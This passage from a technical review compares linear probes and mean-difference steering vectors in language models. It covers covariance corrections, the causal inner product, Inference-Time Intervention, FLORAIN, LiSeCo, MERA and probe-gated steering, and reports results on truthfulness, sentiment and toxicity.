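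For the discriminant, the pattern is exactly the mean difference. If $\pi$ is the share of positive examples, pooling the classes adds the variation between their means to the variation within them, so $\Sigma_h = \Sigma + \pi(1-\pi)\Delta\mu\Delta\mu^\top$. Multiplying by $w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$ gives

$$\Sigma_h w = \big(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta\mu\big)\,\Delta\mu$$

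The bracketed term is again a number. In the two-coordinate example with classes of equal size, multiplying $(1, -0.8)$ by $\Sigma_h$ sets the second coordinate to zero, giving $(0.61, 0)$.

Multiplying a trained probe's weights by the covariance may not give exactly the mean difference, but the result can still be much closer to the true pattern than the weights are. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels, in which a weak signal overlapped with a strong distractor. The weights of an unpenalised logistic regression correlated at 0.44 with the signal's true pattern. A ridge penalty raised the correlation to 0.76. Multiplying the weights by the covariance raised it to at least 0.96, with or without the penalty.

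This is a reason to expect the mean difference to steer better, but not proof that it will. The pattern describes how hidden states with and without the attribute differ, and later layers may use only part of that difference.

### Moving gradually from the discriminant to the mean difference

Most comparisons test a probe against the mean difference and nothing in between. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, instead tested a whole family of directions that runs from one to the other:

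$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ leaves the correction for covariance almost intact. As $\lambda$ grows, the correction fades and the direction approaches the mean difference. In the two-coordinate example, the family looks like this:

| $\lambda$ | Direction before scaling | AUROC | Unit push: movement along $\Delta\mu$ | Unit push: movement along second coordinate |
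|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.80) | 0.88 | 0.78 | −0.62 |
| 1 | (1, −0.40) | 0.84 | 0.93 | −0.37 |
| 10 | (1, −0.07) | 0.77 | 1.00 | −0.07 |
| Infinite | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0 |

In real models, the smallest $\lambda$ is not the best for reading. Sadeghi and Becker estimated $\Sigma$ from fewer examples than the hidden state has coordinates, so their estimate has no inverse and is unreliable in many directions. Adding $\lambda I$ to it solves both problems. They measured $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per coordinate, because the raw scale varies widely between models.

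They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, each at a layer slightly before the middle. For truthfulness, they used the 817 TruthfulQA questions with their true and false reference answers, and for sentiment, 2,000 Yelp reviews. They computed the directions on half of each dataset and tested them on the other half.

Sadeghi and Becker used each direction both as a probe and as a steering vector. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering changed the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured how much steering changed the log-odds of positive words such as "great" against negative ones such as "terrible". They compared all directions at the same average KL divergence on 200 neutral sentences, so that no direction could score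 higher just by disturbing the model more.

In all six combinations of model and attribute, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for reading was. Reading worked best near $\lambda = \tau$, where the AUROC was 0.96–0.98. At the mean difference, the AUROC fell to 0.60–0.89. Steering worked best with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$.

The size of the gap depended on the attribute. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ had 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect, and no direction was clearly better than the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference (99–111% of its effect), and an intermediate direction had 27–56% more effect. Sadeghi and Becker chose the intermediate direction using one half of the test data and measured its gain on the other half, so the gain doesn't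 come from selecting a direction that scored well by chance.

Gemma is the most extreme case. Its mean difference barely separated the classes, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but still steered the model. Most of the vector's length seems to lie along directions that have little to do with the attribute. These directions add noise to the probe's score but apparently interfere little with steering.

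### How much geometry explains

If only the part of a push that lies along $\Delta\mu$ affects the behaviour, we can predict a direction's steering effect from its angle to $\Delta\mu$ and from how hard we can push before reaching the permitted side effect:

$$\frac{\text{effect of } w_\lambda}{\text{effect of } \Delta\mu} \approx \frac{a_\lambda}{a_{\Delta\mu}} \cos(w_\lambda, \Delta\mu)$$

where $a_\lambda$ is the strength at which $w_\lambda$ reaches that side effect. At the probe end of the family, the cosine was 0.25–0.46 and the permitted push was only 1.3–1.5 times as strong as for the mean difference. With a cosine of 0.3 and a push 1.4 times as strong, the predicted effect would be 42% of the mean difference's.

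This rule correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six combinations, but it predicted the size of the effect less accurately. For sentiment in Llama and Qwen, directions at $100\tau$ had 1.29 and 1.51 times the effect of the mean difference, compared with predictions of 1.12 and 1.19. Some of the push at right angles to the mean difference must therefore also have steered sentiment.

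### Do the directions come from the right texts?

The sentiment gain may come partly from a mismatch between the texts used to compute the directions and the prompts used for steering. Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the first 120 words of each review, but steered the model on prompts made of the first 24 words and the phrase about the experience. In a control, they computed the directions from the steering prompts. For truthfulness, they removed an instruction that had appeared only in the steering prompts and used one question-and-answer format throughout.

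The table gives steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. The last two columns show the direction that steered best on the first half of the test data, measured on the second half.

| Attribute | Model | $\lambda = \tau$, different texts | $\lambda = \tau$, matched texts | Best steering direction, different texts | Best steering direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
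| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With matched texts, the sentiment gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The direction at $\lambda = \tau$ also became much weaker at steering sentiment. One plausible explanation is that a mean difference computed from long reviews includes differences that don't matter at the end of a short prompt. Correcting for covariance would remove some of these, and matched texts would leave fewer to remove.

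Truthfulness in Gemma showed the opposite result, but mainly because the mean difference became weaker. Its effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 without the instruction, which makes any other direction look better by comparison. The control is also imperfect because it shortened the reviews as well as matching them. Even so, the best steering direction stayed closer to the mean difference than the best probe did in all six combinations.

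Sadeghi and Becker repeated the measurements at ten depths in each model, and that ordering held in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and attribute. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer the model towards the truth at all. They also tried rotating the hidden state towards a direction instead of adding the direction to it. The ordering was the same in the four combinations where rotation could reach the same side effect.

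It is much less clear whether an intermediate direction steers better than the mean difference. With the original texts, it did so for sentiment at every layer where the mean difference had an effect, but for truthfulness only at some layers. An intermediate $\lambda$ is therefore worth trying only if its steering effect can be tested on separate data.

### A third attribute, and probes trained in the usual way

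The split was weaker for a third attribute, whether a question is beyond the model's knowledge. Sadeghi and Becker asked each model 4,000 factual questions, took six answers to each and labelled a question "unknown" if none was correct. They then steered the models towards "unknown" to see whether the models would say "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer.

The mean difference worked well on uncertain errors, which are wrong answers that the model seldom repeated when asked again. It turned an additional 44% of them into "I don't know" in Llama, 30% in Qwen and 18% in Gemma, compared with 2–5% of the errors that the models repeated consistently. When its side effect was equally large, the probe direction converted 32%, 28% and 18% of uncertain errors, so it was clearly worse only in Llama. Random directions converted 7%, 9% and 1%.

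Sadeghi and Becker calculated all these directions from averages and covariances, without training a probe. When there are more coordinates than examples, a logistic probe trained with almost no regularization penalty tends towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. The direction perpendicular to that boundary may not belong to the family they studied, so their results don't directly show how it would steer the model.

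Sadeghi and Becker's results may still help explain why better-trained probes don't necessarily steer better. RAPTOR's ridge penalty has a similar effect to $\lambda$. When it is very heavy, the probe's weights point along the mean difference of the rescaled hidden states. Gao and colleagues chose the penalty by classification accuracy, which favours directions that read the attribute well. If the pattern in Sadeghi and Becker's family also holds for trained probes, a probe trained with a heavier penalty might steer better.

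Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama-2-7B-Chat along mean differences for 36 behaviours. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were better separated along the mean-difference direction. Braun compared different behaviours, while Sadeghi and Becker compared directions for the same attribute. An attribute that is easy to read may therefore well be easier to steer, even if the direction that reads it best isn't the best one for steering it.

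### Carrying directions from one model to another

A probe and a steering vector are also different mathematical objects, so they convert differently between models. Suppose model B's hidden state is always twice model A's. A steering vector component of 1 in A then corresponds to 2 in B, while a probe weight of 1 in A must become 0.5 in B to keep the score the same.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between their models on 12,800 neutral texts. With $M_{A \to B}$ for the map from A's hidden states to B's and $M_{B \to A}$ for the reverse, the two kinds of direction transfer as

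$$\text{steering vector: } v_B = M_{A \to B}\, v_A \qquad\qquad \text{probe: } w_B = M_{B \to A}^\top\, w_A$$

The second rule follows from writing A's hidden state in terms of B's. Since $h_A \approx M_{B \to A} h_B$ plus a constant, the score $w_A \cdot h_A$ is approximately $(M_{B \to A}^\top w_A) \cdot h_B$ plus a constant.

Probes and steering vectors need different rules for transfer between models, and a direction transferred by the wrong rule can lose most of its accuracy or effect. Probes transferred to Gemma by the rule for steering vectors kept at most 17% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes. Gemma's mean differences had almost no steering effect when transferred to the other two models by the rule for probes. When transferred by the rule for steering vectors, they had 62–81% of the effect of those models' own mean differences.

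Even under the right rules, probes transferred between models better than mean differences did. For truthfulness and sentiment, probes kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC, while mean differences kept 44–93% of the target model's steering effect. The mean difference kept less than the probe in 11 of 12 cases. This suggests that the models are more alike in how we can read an attribute than in how we can change it.

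The evidence for this is weaker than for the split within a model. An AUROC can't go above 1, so a probe can lose much of its separation while its AUROC hardly changes. When separation is measured by $d'$ instead, the probes kept only 65–79% of it, and they did better than the mean differences in 9 of 12 cases. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral ones, which may explain some of the lost steering effect. The 12 cases come from just three models, and nine were inconclusive by the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

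### The causal inner product

So far, the covariance of the hidden states has connected the two kinds of direction. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, derive a different connection from the way a model chooses its next token. After the last layer, the model compares the hidden state $h$ with a vector $u_y$ for each token $y$ in its vocabulary:

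$$P(y \mid h) \propto \exp(h \cdot u_y)$$

The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are $h \cdot (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}})$. If $u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}$, $u_{\text{woman}} - u_{\text{man}}$ and the differences for other such pairs all point in roughly the same direction $r$, we can use $r$ to read gender from the hidden state $h$.

A trained probe can pick up attributes that merely happen to occur together in the training texts, but $r$ doesn't. If the French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French might also learn to detect whether a text is about men. Steering with that probe could then shift a text toward being about men as well as toward French.

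But even $r$ isn't necessarily a good steering vector. Adding a vector $s$ to $h$ changes the log-odds for gender by an amount proportional to $s \cdot r_{\text{gender}}$ and those for capitalisation by an amount proportional to $s \cdot r_{\text{capital}}$. To increase the log-odds for gender without affecting capitalisation, we need the first product to be positive and the second to be zero. Suppose $r_{\text{gender}} = (1, 0)$ and $r_{\text{capital}} = (0.8, 0.6)$. Adding $r_{\text{gender}}$ changes the log-odds for gender by 1 unit, but also changes those for capitalisation by 0.8 units. Adding $(0.6, -0.8)$ changes the log-odds for gender by 0.6 units and leaves those for capitalisation unchanged.

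Park and colleagues call two attributes causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, like gender and capitalisation. Switching from English to French and from English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't do both. They define a causal inner product as one under which the reading directions of separable attributes are at right angles:

$$\langle r_W, r_Z \rangle_C = r_W^\top M r_Z = 0$$

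The steering direction for attribute $W$ is then $M r_W$, since its ordinary product with every separable $r_Z$ is zero. Park and colleagues estimate $M$ as the inverse of the covariance of the token vectors, with every token in the vocabulary counted equally:

$$s_W = \mathrm{Cov}(u)^{-1} r_W$$

Ordinary angles between directions are unreliable here because training doesn't determine them. If we doubled one coordinate of every hidden state and halved the same coordinate of every token vector, the angles would change but the model's predictions would stay exactly the same.

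The theory predicts that steering along $s_W$ changes the target attribute without changing separable ones. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes this as an ideal setting in which steering would be lossless and safe. The prediction depends on the strong assumptions that each attribute has a single direction shared by all its word pairs, that there are enough separable attributes to span the whole space, and that knowing one attribute of a randomly chosen word reveals little about the others. These assumptions still allow a family of possible matrices, from which Park and colleagues chose the simplest.

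Their tests with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 fit the predictions fairly well. For 26 of 27 attributes, the word pairs lined up with a shared direction much better than random pairs did. After "Long live the", adding the steering direction for gender made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. Adding this direction raised the odds of "queen" relative to "king" without changing the odds of "King" relative to "king".

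The right angles between attributes are weaker evidence than the steering tests, which measured the effect on the model's output. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that these right angles appear practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions tend to be nearly at right angles.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent can push the directions for independent attributes towards right angles in ordinary Euclidean geometry. When it does, the direction that reads an attribute also works for steering it, so the correction may not be needed.

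The causal inner product also applies only to the last layer, where token vectors act directly on the hidden state. Most steering is done in earlier layers, and truthfulness has no obvious word pairs like "king" and "queen". In such cases, the covariance of the hidden states is easier to use. The two conversions would agree if that covariance were proportional to the inverse covariance of the token vectors, but there is no general reason to expect this.

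### Steering with a probe by moving the predictions

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, keep the probe but change how the edit uses it. They argue that adding a probe's weights to a hidden state is a "type mismatch", because the weights are a rule for scoring hidden states and not a displacement. Their alternative, dual steering, adds the weights to the average token vector that the model predicts:

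$$\phi(h) = \sum_y P(y \mid h)\, u_y, \qquad \phi(h_{\text{new}}) = \phi(h) + t\,w$$

and then finds the hidden state that produces this new average. For a small step, this is the same as adding $t\,\mathrm{Cov}_h(u)^{-1} w$ to the hidden state, where $\mathrm{Cov}_h(u)$ is the covariance of the token vectors weighted by their predicted probabilities. The formula resembles the one from the causal inner product, but the correction now depends on the context.

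They proved that any hidden state that reaches a given probe score with the smallest possible KL divergence from the original predictions lies on this path. If the predictions always split neatly into a choice of the target attribute's value and a choice of everything else, that state also changes everything else as little as possible. For example, an ideal edit for gender after "He is my" would move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged.

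In one example with Gemma-3-4B, the text ended with "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and the edit was meant to make the next word a third-person verb. Adding the probe's weights in the ordinary way moved a lot of probability to unrelated words such as "to" before the edit reached its target. Dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".

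This suggests that some of the trouble with probe weights comes from how we apply them, not only from what the probe has learned. But the proof assumes that the probe's probabilities are correct at every possible hidden state. If a probe for French has also learned to detect men, dual steering will still target that probe's score.

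## Choosing where and when to intervene, with and without a probe

In most of the experiments on directions, researchers fixed the layer in advance and steered every text in the same way. They can also use a probe to choose where to edit, or to decide at each token whether to edit and how strongly, though there are ways to do both without a probe.

### How Inference-Time Intervention picks its heads

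Inference-Time Intervention uses probes only to choose where to edit. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 attention heads, each with an output of 128 numbers, and Li and colleagues wanted to edit only the heads most closely related to truthfulness. They proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on 5,918 question-answer pairs made from the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, and store each head's output at the last token of the answer.
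2. Train one probe per head to tell true answers from false ones, and rank the heads by the probe's accuracy on pairs left out of training.
3. For each of the top $K$ heads, compute the mean difference between true and false answers, scale it to length 1 to get $\theta$, and measure the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the head's outputs along $\theta$.
4. While the model writes an answer, add $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to the output of each selected head at every token.

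With $o_l^h$ for the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $Q_l^h$ for the matrix that converts this output to the size of the hidden state, the attention step becomes

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h} Q_l^h \big( o_l^h + \alpha\, \sigma_l^h\, \theta_l^h \big)$$

where $\theta$ is zero for heads outside the top $K$. Because of $\sigma$, the push is larger in heads whose outputs vary more. With $\alpha = 15$, a head with $\sigma = 0.2$ moves by 3 and a head with $\sigma = 0.02$ by 0.3. Fifteen standard deviations is far outside a head's usual range, but each head contributes only a small part of the hidden state.

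Li and colleagues can add the push to the model's bias terms because it is the same for every text. The edited model then runs as fast as the original.

Inference-Time Intervention edits $K = 48$ attention heads with strength $\alpha = 15$, values chosen by testing different settings on a tenth of the questions. As $\alpha$ increases, the truthful-times-informative score rises and then falls. It falls because the model increasingly answers "I have no comment", which counts as truthful but not as informative.

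### Whether probe accuracy finds the right heads

Li and colleagues compared their ranking with two other ways of choosing where to edit, tuning the strength separately for each. Editing every head gave a score of 35.4%, compared with 42.3% for the top-ranked heads and 30.5% for the unedited model. For the second alternative, they trained a single probe on the outputs of all heads together and edited the individual coordinates with the largest weights. The model then gave more truthful answers (55.3%, compared with 45.1% for the top-ranked heads), but many were uninformative, so the score was 39.2%. The KL divergence on ordinary web text was also higher, at 1.95, compared with 0.27 for the top-ranked heads.

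Editing a few whole heads worked better than editing all of them or editing selected single coordinates. But the comparison didn't include editing 48 randomly chosen heads, so it doesn't show whether probe accuracy is a good way to choose which heads to edit.

The ranking may not distinguish between heads. *RealControlBench* (2026) applied the method to simple instructions, such as writing in lowercase or ending with a fixed phrase. For each instruction, between 643 and 745 heads classified the validation examples perfectly, so tie-breaking determined which 48 the method edited. For the fixed ending, 650 heads had perfect accuracy, yet the edited model never followed the instruction. *LocUS* (2026) also found high probe accuracy spread widely across heads and layers.

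A second difficulty is that a head whose activations distinguish correct from incorrect answers may have no effect on the output, or the wrong one. *COMPASS* (2026) points out that we can compute a mean difference between correct and incorrect answers for any head, whether or not its output affects what the model writes. Steering the heads that best separated correct from incorrect answers lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 40.8% to 23.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.8% to 30.6% in Qwen3-4B. Steering the heads that most shifted the scores for the next token in the intended direction improved accuracy in three models on several mathematics benchmarks.

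*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) includes the random control missing from the original comparison. It studies conflicts between instructions of different priority and chooses heads by direct logit attribution, which measures how much a head's output adds directly to the score of a particular next token. Steering a random half of the heads worked much worse and made the output collapse about 17 times as often. Steering only the heads the method had rejected was worse still, and in some settings worse than not steering. Choosing heads with a gradient-based criterion, which takes more compute but includes a head's indirect effects through later layers, worked about as well as direct attribution.

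These better criteria don't use a probe, but that alone doesn't explain their success. *ChainSearch* (2026) also chose heads without a probe, by how far apart the two classes lie along the mean difference, and these heads had no consistent advantage over random ones on a synthetic search task. This is weak evidence about the choice of heads, because steering didn't reliably help on that task at any position. Still, the criteria that worked measure a head's effect on the output, while a probe's accuracy and the separation along a mean difference both measure how readable an attribute is.

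### FLORAIN: one layer, no probe

Jiang and colleagues' method, FLORAIN, edits all the heads in one layer, so it doesn't need to rank them. They test candidate layers and choose the one that gives the best results on validation questions, which was layer 11 for Llama-7B, 12 for Llama3-8B and 14 for Llama2-chat-13B.

FLORAIN also replaces the fixed push with a small trained map. Let $a$ be the outputs of all heads in the layer, joined into one vector of $D$ numbers (4,096 in Llama3-8B). The edited vector is

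$$f(a) = \big(I + L(a)R^\top\big)a + s, \qquad L_i(a) = \tanh(W_i \circ a + b_i)$$

where $L_i$ is the $i$-th of the $k$ columns of $L$, $\circ$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and training sets $R$, $W$, $b$ and $s$. If $k = 1$, the edit adds two things to $a$. One is the fixed vector $s$, as in ordinary steering. The other is the vector $L(a)$ multiplied by the number $R \cdot a$, and both of these depend on the text. The function tanh keeps every entry of $L(a)$ between −1 and 1, which stabilises training. The map is called low-rank because $k$ is small compared with $D$, so there are far fewer numbers to train than in a full $D \times D$ matrix.

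To train the map, Jiang and colleagues need a target. For each question $q$, they describe the region of desirable answers as an ellipsoid with centre $\mu_q$, shape $\Sigma$ and size $\rho_q$:

$$\mathcal{M}_q = \{x : (x - \mu_q)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu_q) \le \rho_q\}$$

The expression on the left of the inequality is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre,

$$c(x, \mu_q) = (x - \mu_q)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu_q)$$

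It counts a deviation as small if desirable answers often vary that much in the same direction. The loss measures how far each edited vector still is from the ellipsoid:

$$\min_f \sum_q \sum_i \Big[\max\big(0,\; \sqrt{c(f(a_i), \mu_q)} - \sqrt{\rho_q}\,\big)\Big]^2$$

The inner sum covers both desirable and undesirable answers. As an example of the loss, suppose two coordinates have variances 4 and 1, no covariance, a centre at zero and $\rho_q = 1$. The point $(2, 0)$ has a squared distance, scaled by variance, of $4/4 = 1$, so it lies on the edge and its loss is 0. The point $(0, 2)$ is at the same Euclidean distance from the centre, but its scaled squared distance is $4/1 = 4$, so its loss is $(2 - 1)^2 = 1$.

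TruthfulQA has fewer than ten reference answers per question, far too few to estimate an ellipsoid in 4,096 dimensions. Jiang and colleagues therefore use one $\Sigma$ for all questions and shrink its off-diagonal entries towards zero. They start the centre at the average desirable answer to the question and move it further from the undesirable ones:

$$\mu_q = \mu_q^+ + \lambda\left(\alpha\,\frac{\mu_q^+ - \mu_q^-}{\lVert \mu_q^+ - \mu_q^- \rVert} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\mu^+ - \mu^-}{\lVert \mu^+ - \mu^- \rVert}\right)$$

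Here $\mu_q^+$ and $\mu_q^-$ are averages for one question, and $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are averages over all questions. With the usual settings, $\lambda = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, most of the shift follows the overall mean difference, so FLORAIN still relies on the same kind of direction as Inference-Time Intervention. FLORAIN then makes $\rho_q$ just large enough to include every desirable answer to the question. After training, the model needs only $f$, which is the same for every question.

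### The comparison on TruthfulQA

Jiang and colleagues tested both methods on TruthfulQA, along with a prompt containing 50 example questions and answers. The table gives the truthful-times-informative score as a percentage. ITI stands for Inference-Time Intervention.

| Method | Llama-7B | Llama3-8B | Llama2-chat-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 21.15 | 32.88 | 51.87 |
| ITI | 26.52 | 35.92 | 57.02 |
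| FLORAIN | 31.46 | 36.78 | 60.68 |
| Few-shot prompt | 36.13 | 36.32 | 55.97 |
| Few-shot prompt and ITI | 40.63 | 40.63 | 56.78 |
| Few-shot prompt and FLORAIN | 45.31 | 42.15 | 61.14 |

FLORAIN beat ITI on all three models, although on Llama3-8B the gap was less than one percentage point. On Llama-7B, the few-shot prompt alone did better than either edit. Prompting and editing also worked well together, and FLORAIN with the prompt had the highest score on every model. (The scores for the prompt with ITI are identical on Llama-7B and Llama3-8B, so one of them may be a copying error.)

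FLORAIN makes an edit that depends on the text, at a single layer, while ITI adds fixed vectors to heads spread over many layers. These differences could also explain the improvement, so the comparison doesn't show that dropping the probe caused it. Jiang and colleagues think that editing a single layer avoids misleading changes in later ones, but the comparison doesn't test that separately.

Jiang and colleagues also tuned the two methods unevenly. They chose FLORAIN's layer, $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ on validation data but kept ITI's published settings. ITI's KL divergence on Llama-7B was 0.07 in their runs, compared with 0.27 in Li and colleagues' run, so ITI seems to have made a much weaker edit. However, the two teams' scores aren't comparable, because they used different models as judges. FLORAIN's KL divergence was 0.09, close to ITI's 0.07, so it increased truthfulness more while changing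 the model by a similar amount. We don't know which method would do better if both changed the model more.

A second task was to reduce toxic text from GPT-2 Large, whose unedited outputs were toxic 25% of the time. ITI lowered this to 12% and FLORAIN to 10%, and FLORAIN's text was more fluent. A third method, MiMiC, which edits activations to match the mean and covariance of those for non-toxic text, reached 9%, with fluency between that of the other two. The three methods differ in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the probe's effect either. To isolate it, we would need to keep ITI's push and change only how it selects heads.

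### Pushing only when a probe calls for it

ITI and FLORAIN edit every text. A probe can instead limit the edit to hidden states that seem to need it. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) uses one probe to determine when to edit, in which direction and by how much.

They train a probe at each layer to predict an attribute, such as how toxic a text is, and choose the highest probability $p$ they will accept. At each new token, LiSeCo looks for the smallest push $\theta$ that brings the probe's output down to $p$:

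$$\min_\theta \lVert \theta \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sigma\big(w \cdot (x + \theta)\big) \le p$$

Here $\sigma$ is again the sigmoid function. The solution is RAPTOR's rule for setting its strength, applied in the opposite direction. If the probe's output is above $p$, LiSeCo moves the hidden state against $w$ just far enough to reach $p$, and otherwise it leaves the state unchanged. It does this at every layer after the eighth and can also enforce a minimum output, for instance to make a text more negative.

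Cheng and Amo Alonso tested LiSeCo on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. The probes' scores always ended up in the requested range, as the constraint guarantees. In the generated text, stricter limits consistently produced fewer toxic or negative continuations, but even the strictest didn't eliminate them. The theory would guarantee the right text only if the probe were correct at every hidden state the model could reach, including states that exist only because of the edit.

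LiSeCo preserved text quality well. The perplexity of its output, which measures how improbable the text is under another language model, stayed close to that of the unedited model's output. For sentiment, LiSeCo was about as effective as Linear-AcT and more effective than the other baselines, including ActAdd, which adds the difference between the hidden states for two prompts such as "love" and "hate". But the baselines also push in different directions from LiSeCo, so we can't attribute its results to the gate alone.

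The gate's reliability also depends on the probe's training data. Cheng and Amo Alonso trained a probe on English and Spanish sentences and used it to make the models continue English prompts in Spanish. On prompts like the training data, a language classifier gave Gemma's continuations an average 0.91 probability of being Spanish. This fell to 0.61 on speeches from the European Parliament and 0.29 on computer code, while Llama and Mistral stayed at 0.89 or above. Gemma often switched to French or Portuguese. A probe trained only on English and Spanish hasn't been trained to distinguish Spanish from French, so it may classify a French continuation as Spanish.

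LiSeCo worked less well when the prompt already showed the unwanted attribute, and it sometimes took several tokens to have an effect. Cheng et al. (2025) argue in *Steering When Necessary* that intervening after detecting a problem is often too late, so their method goes back and corrects the tokens that have already gone wrong. It outperformed their baselines on TruthfulQA and six multiple-choice datasets.

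### Checking that the gate helps before using it

LiSeCo leaves the user to choose the limit. In *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025) choose it by testing whether steering makes the model more accurate. Their method, Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention (MERA), trains a linear probe to predict the model's error, defined as 1 minus the probability the model gives to the correct answer. When the predicted error exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, MERA shifts the internal representation by the smallest amount that lowers the predicted error to $\alpha$, using the same rule as LiSeCo but without the sigmoid.

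To find $\alpha$, they try $K$ candidate values on $N$ labelled questions that the probe hasn't seen. They accept a threshold only if it raises accuracy by more than

$$\epsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the smallest gain worth having and $\delta$ the accepted risk of a false positive. If no candidate passes, MERA doesn't steer on that task at all. This is a demanding test. With ten candidates, $\delta = 0.01$, $\epsilon = 0$ and 250 questions, accuracy has to rise by more than 12 percentage points.

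Hedström and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on spam detection, yes-or-no questions, sentiment and two sets of exam questions. They scored each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved or, if accuracy fell, by the share of the original accuracy it lost. Going from 60% to 80% accuracy scores +0.5, and going from 60% to 45% scores −0.25.

They also applied the same procedure to other vectors, including the mean difference between the 100 questions with the highest error and the 100 with the lowest. In that version, the projection onto the mean difference replaces the probe's score, so the gate needs no probe. The table averages the published scores over four of the datasets, all six models and two ways of reading the answer, for 48 settings in total. It leaves out the professional-level exam questions, where two methods have identical rows.

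| Vector | Fixed strength: average score | Fixed strength: settings made worse | Gate and calibration: average score | Gate and calibration: settings improved | Gate and calibration: settings made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error probe | 0.01 | 7 | 0.22 | 22 | 2 |
| Mean difference | −0.01 | 21 | 0.09 | 14 | 0 |
| Logistic probe for the model's own answer | −0.09 | 19 | 0.02 | 6 | 0 |

The gate and calibration together made steering much safer with all three vectors. The error probe lowered the score in two settings, by only 0.01. Much of this safety comes from not steering, since MERA left accuracy unchanged in half the settings even with its best vector.

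The gate's own contribution is less clear. Adding the error probe's weights at a fixed strength hardly changed accuracy, so part of the gain may come from finding a suitable strength. For the mean difference, the gated version also edits every layer and token, while the fixed version edits only one layer.

With the gate in place, the error probe did better than the mean difference, although the mean difference does better in most results for plain steering. This is probably because MERA uses one vector both to detect errors and to correct them, and a probe is usually the better detector. The logistic probe is a poor comparison because it predicts which answer the model will give rather than whether that answer is wrong.

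### A probe for the gate and a mean difference for the push

If probes read better and mean differences steer better, it makes sense to combine them. Sadeghi and Becker did this on PopQA, a set of factual questions, where they steered models towards saying "I don't know". Steering on every question turned many uncertain errors into "I don't know" answers, but it also made the models decline to answer some questions they would have answered correctly.

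In the gated version, a probe reads the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model starts its answer. It flags any question that scores higher than 90% of the questions the model answers correctly. Only flagged questions get the push along the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance that the gate would pass if it kept at least 80% of the ungated push's gain on uncertain errors and lost at most half as many correct answers.

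They compared it with a probe-free gate based on the entropy of the first answer token,

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \ln p(v)$$

which is 0 when the model is certain of the token and grows as the probability spreads over more alternatives. The threshold was again the 90th percentile for correctly answered questions. The table shows how many more answers became "I don't know", in percentage points.

| Model | Gate | Uncertain errors | Correct answers | Gain kept | Cost paid | Passed |
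|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 44.4 | 7.5 | | | |
| Llama | Probe | 28.9 | 2.5 | 65% | 33% | No |
| Llama | Entropy | 40.0 | 3.4 | 90% | 46% | Yes |
| Qwen | None | 30.1 | 3.0 | | | |
| Qwen | Probe | 25.2 | 0.8 | 84% | 29% | Yes |
| Qwen | Entropy | 22.8 | 1.3 | 76% | 43% | No |
| Gemma | None | 18.3 | 0.8 | | | |
| Gemma | Probe | 17.4 | 0.6 | 95% | 80% | No |
| Gemma | Entropy | 18.0 | 0.6 | 98% | 80% | No |

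The probe gate substantially reduced the number of correct answers lost to steering in Llama and Qwen but passed only in Qwen, where it also passed with thresholds from the 85th to the 95th percentile. In Llama, it failed at every threshold tested, because settings loose enough to keep 80% of the gain from steering also kept more than half of the losses. The entropy gate passed only in Llama. The failures in Gemma mean little, because steering without a gate lost only five of the model's 644 correct answers, and each gate reduced this to four.

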